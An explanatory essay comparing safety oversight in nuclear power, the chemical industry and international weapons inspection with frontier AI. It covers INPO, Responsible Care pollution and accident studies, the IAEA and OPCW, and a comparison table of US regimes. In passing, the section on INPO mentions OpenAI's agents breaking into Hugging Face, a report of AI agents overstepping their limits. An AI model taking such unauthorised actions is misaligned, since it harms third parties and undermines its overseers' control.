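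The physicists deserve credit for raising the problem themselves, checking it and getting the right answer. But everyone who checked it worked on the project, and secrecy kept outsiders from looking for a mistake the checkers might share. Scientists at the same laboratory later made a serious mistake about fusion. They expected the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to release about 6 megatons, but it released 15 because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would react. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

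Bethe could rely on well-understood physics, but AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting what a new model will be able to do. They therefore have more reason to let outsiders check their judgement.

### How nuclear plants inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The founders of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later told the US regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), that within two months many people in the industry had decided they needed a way to help each other focus on safety. According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, INPO evaluates plants, accredits training programmes, analyses accidents and other events, and helps struggling plants.

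Each evaluation team combines INPO staff with experienced people from other utilities. It watches the plant's staff at work, compares what it sees with INPO's standards and discusses the problems with managers. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know about it. In 2011 INPO was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

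Reactor owners also faced financial pressure. Under the Price-Anderson Act, every owner has to contribute if an accident anywhere in the country costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. The limit set in 2023 was about $158 million per reactor, payable over several years, so a company with 20 reactors could owe nearly $3.2 billion for an accident at another company's plant. Jack Devanney, a fierce critic of the NRC, calls this a "suicide pact" and writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The industry's mutual insurer also considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums.

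INPO could also rely on the NRC's power to shut down plants. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company's board to act, and the company's top executives left.

The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO closely, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The record supports him, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from INPO, because every US nuclear utility joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* says the regulator placed 90 of 95 reactors in its top category for 2025, a result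 consistent with all three explanations. INPO has also had failures. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor vessel's steel lid, which neither INPO nor the NRC had caught.

The conditions that helped INPO are largely missing in AI. US utilities were mostly regional monopolies when they founded it, so they could share safety information without losing customers. AI developers compete directly and don't insure each other, so Anthropic and Google did not have to help pay for the damage when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

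INPO may find its work harder as the industry changes, because peer pressure is weaker among companies that have had little contact. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO acknowledges that it has had little communication with some new reactor companies, many of which are developing very small reactors.

Copying INPO has also proved difficult. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the presidential commission on the spill considered a similar body for oil drilling that might share its evaluations with insurers and regulators (Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010)). The commission argued that the whole industry's reputation depended on its worst performers (World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*). It wanted a safety body independent of the industry's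 lobbyists, but oil companies set one up within their main trade association. The companies also had no legal obligation to pay for each other's spills.

### The chemical industry's code

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion turned against the whole chemical industry, and the main US trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. The association's members had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices, but each company chose its own targets and assessed its own progress. A board member of the association described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

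King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the companies that joined reduced their pollution faster than those that did not. They used the US government's Toxic Release Inventory, to which plants must report their emissions each year. The data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with those expected for a plant of its size and type, and measured how the gap changed from year to year.

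Members started out dirtier than comparable companies, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the difference in the rate of improvement was no longer statistically significant. That analysis relied only on companies that joined or left, and membership grew only from 130 to 160. The safer conclusion is that the study found no sign of a benefit.

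Total emissions, weighted for toxicity, still fell by nearly half across the industry, and non-members improved faster after 1990 than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes how a company with a poor record can join to look respectable and then skip the expensive work, which could also explain the members' record.

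Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger criticised the study because companies had chosen whether to join. If those with the most difficult pollution problems were more likely to join, the programme would look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also distrusted the figures that King and Lenox had used to estimate plant size. A plant whose output fell by 20% might report the ratio of its output to the previous year's as 0.8, 8 or 80 (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*).

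In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated that joining the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, equivalent to about four years of the industry's usual progress in reducing pollution. To isolate the effect of membership, they used factors that affected whether a company joined but should not have directly affected a particular plant's pollution. An earlier version of the paper found no difference on average, with increases of 7% to 9% in some analyses of air pollution, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Neither version found that the programme reduced pollution overall.

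The same two researchers found a much better result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. When they compared members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66. The benefit could therefore be large or modest, but both estimates show a reduction in accidents.

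A plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. Some evidence suggests that Responsible Care also protected reputations. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the programme began.

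From 2005 the industry made outside certification compulsory, as many critics had asked. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no clear effect of certification on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) found no clear effect on accidents either. Both studies could have missed a small benefit. But certifiers mainly checked whether a company had the right management system, and a company can have one and still pollute. Reviews of whether an AI company followed its own procedures have the same limitation.

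By then the law also required some of what Responsible Care asked for. Under the US Clean Air Act, plants with large amounts of certain hazardous chemicals must list them, work out how a catastrophic accident could happen and carry out a plan to prevent it (Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*). A voluntary programme adds less when non-members must do much of the same work.

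### International inspectors

Some inspectors check governments as well as companies. Countries that promise not to acquire nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors measure the material, compare it with the country's records, and use seals and cameras to detect tampering. They watch for missing amounts as small as 8 kilograms of plutonium. This works well for declared material, but Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. The agency later gained wider powers in countries that agreed to them.

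The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects chemical plants and monitored the destruction of declared weapons, which finished in 2023. Many dangerous chemicals have ordinary uses, which makes its task harder. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another's territory, but none has. Syria joined in 2013 and later used chemical weapons again, so even inspectors with legal powers depend on governments' support.

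### Four fields compared

The table compares the main arrangements in the United States.

| | Frontier AI | Biology | Nuclear power | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | The developer, sometimes with outside evaluators | Biosafety committees, with federal review of the riskiest work | The NRC and INPO | Government agencies, plus certifiers for Responsible Care members |
| At what stage | Mostly before release | Before the experiment, with some later checks | Before construction and throughout operation | Before a new chemical goes on sale and during production |
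| Legal force | Partial: California makes large developers follow their own frameworks | Mostly a funding condition; law for about 60 listed agents | Full: no plant can run without a licence | Law for many hazards; Responsible Care is voluntary |
| Physical material to control | Advanced chips, but model weights are easy to copy | Microbes and made-to-order DNA, but microbes multiply | Uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and measurable | Many chemicals, often with ordinary uses |
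| Inspection | By agreement with the developer | Regular for listed agents, mostly local otherwise | NRC inspectors based at each plant; INPO about every two years | Government visits, often infrequent |
| Incident reporting | Within 15 days in California, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Immediate for the loss or release of a listed agent | Within about an hour of declaring an emergency | Immediate for large toxic releases |
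| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation in California | Loss of funding; criminal charges for some breaches involving listed agents | Fines, closure or criminal charges | Fines or criminal charges |

Nuclear power has the strictest arrangements in nearly every row. The NRC publishes a yearly report on unusual events that could affect public safety, including those that do not become disasters. It listed nine for 2025, according to PRIA's *Nine Nuclear 'Abnormal Occurrences' Detailed in 2025 Report* (2026).

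The most important features seem to be that someone can impose a serious penalty on the operator and that its inspectors know enough to recognise bad practice. INPO had both, while Responsible Care in its early years had neither. King and Lenox similarly suggest that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". The certification results suggest that adding outsiders without strong penalties achieves little. Shared liability probably helped INPO too, because it gave each company a financial reason to care about the others' safety.

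Four fields are far too few to establish this. Even if each of the table's seven rows had only two possible values, there would be 128 combinations, and the table contains at most four. Nuclear power also differs from the other fields in ways the table leaves out. Its plants are few, expensive and slow to change, whereas an AI company can train several new models in a year. The chemical studies measured success by counting emissions and accidents, and nobody has a comparable measure for AI.

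A good safety record can also come with harms that the table does not show. After Three Mile Island, US utilities finished dozens of reactors already under construction but ordered almost no new ones for decades, partly because of strict regulation. The country therefore burned more coal and gas than it otherwise might have, and the resulting air pollution killed people.

Comparisons within one industry give better evidence because the companies face similar hazards. Researchers could compare AI developers before and after they join a safety code, or compare members with non-members. King and Lenox could make such comparisons in the chemical industry only because the law required plants to report their emissions every year, whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care. AI developers have no equivalent duty to publish all their incidents and near misses in a common format.
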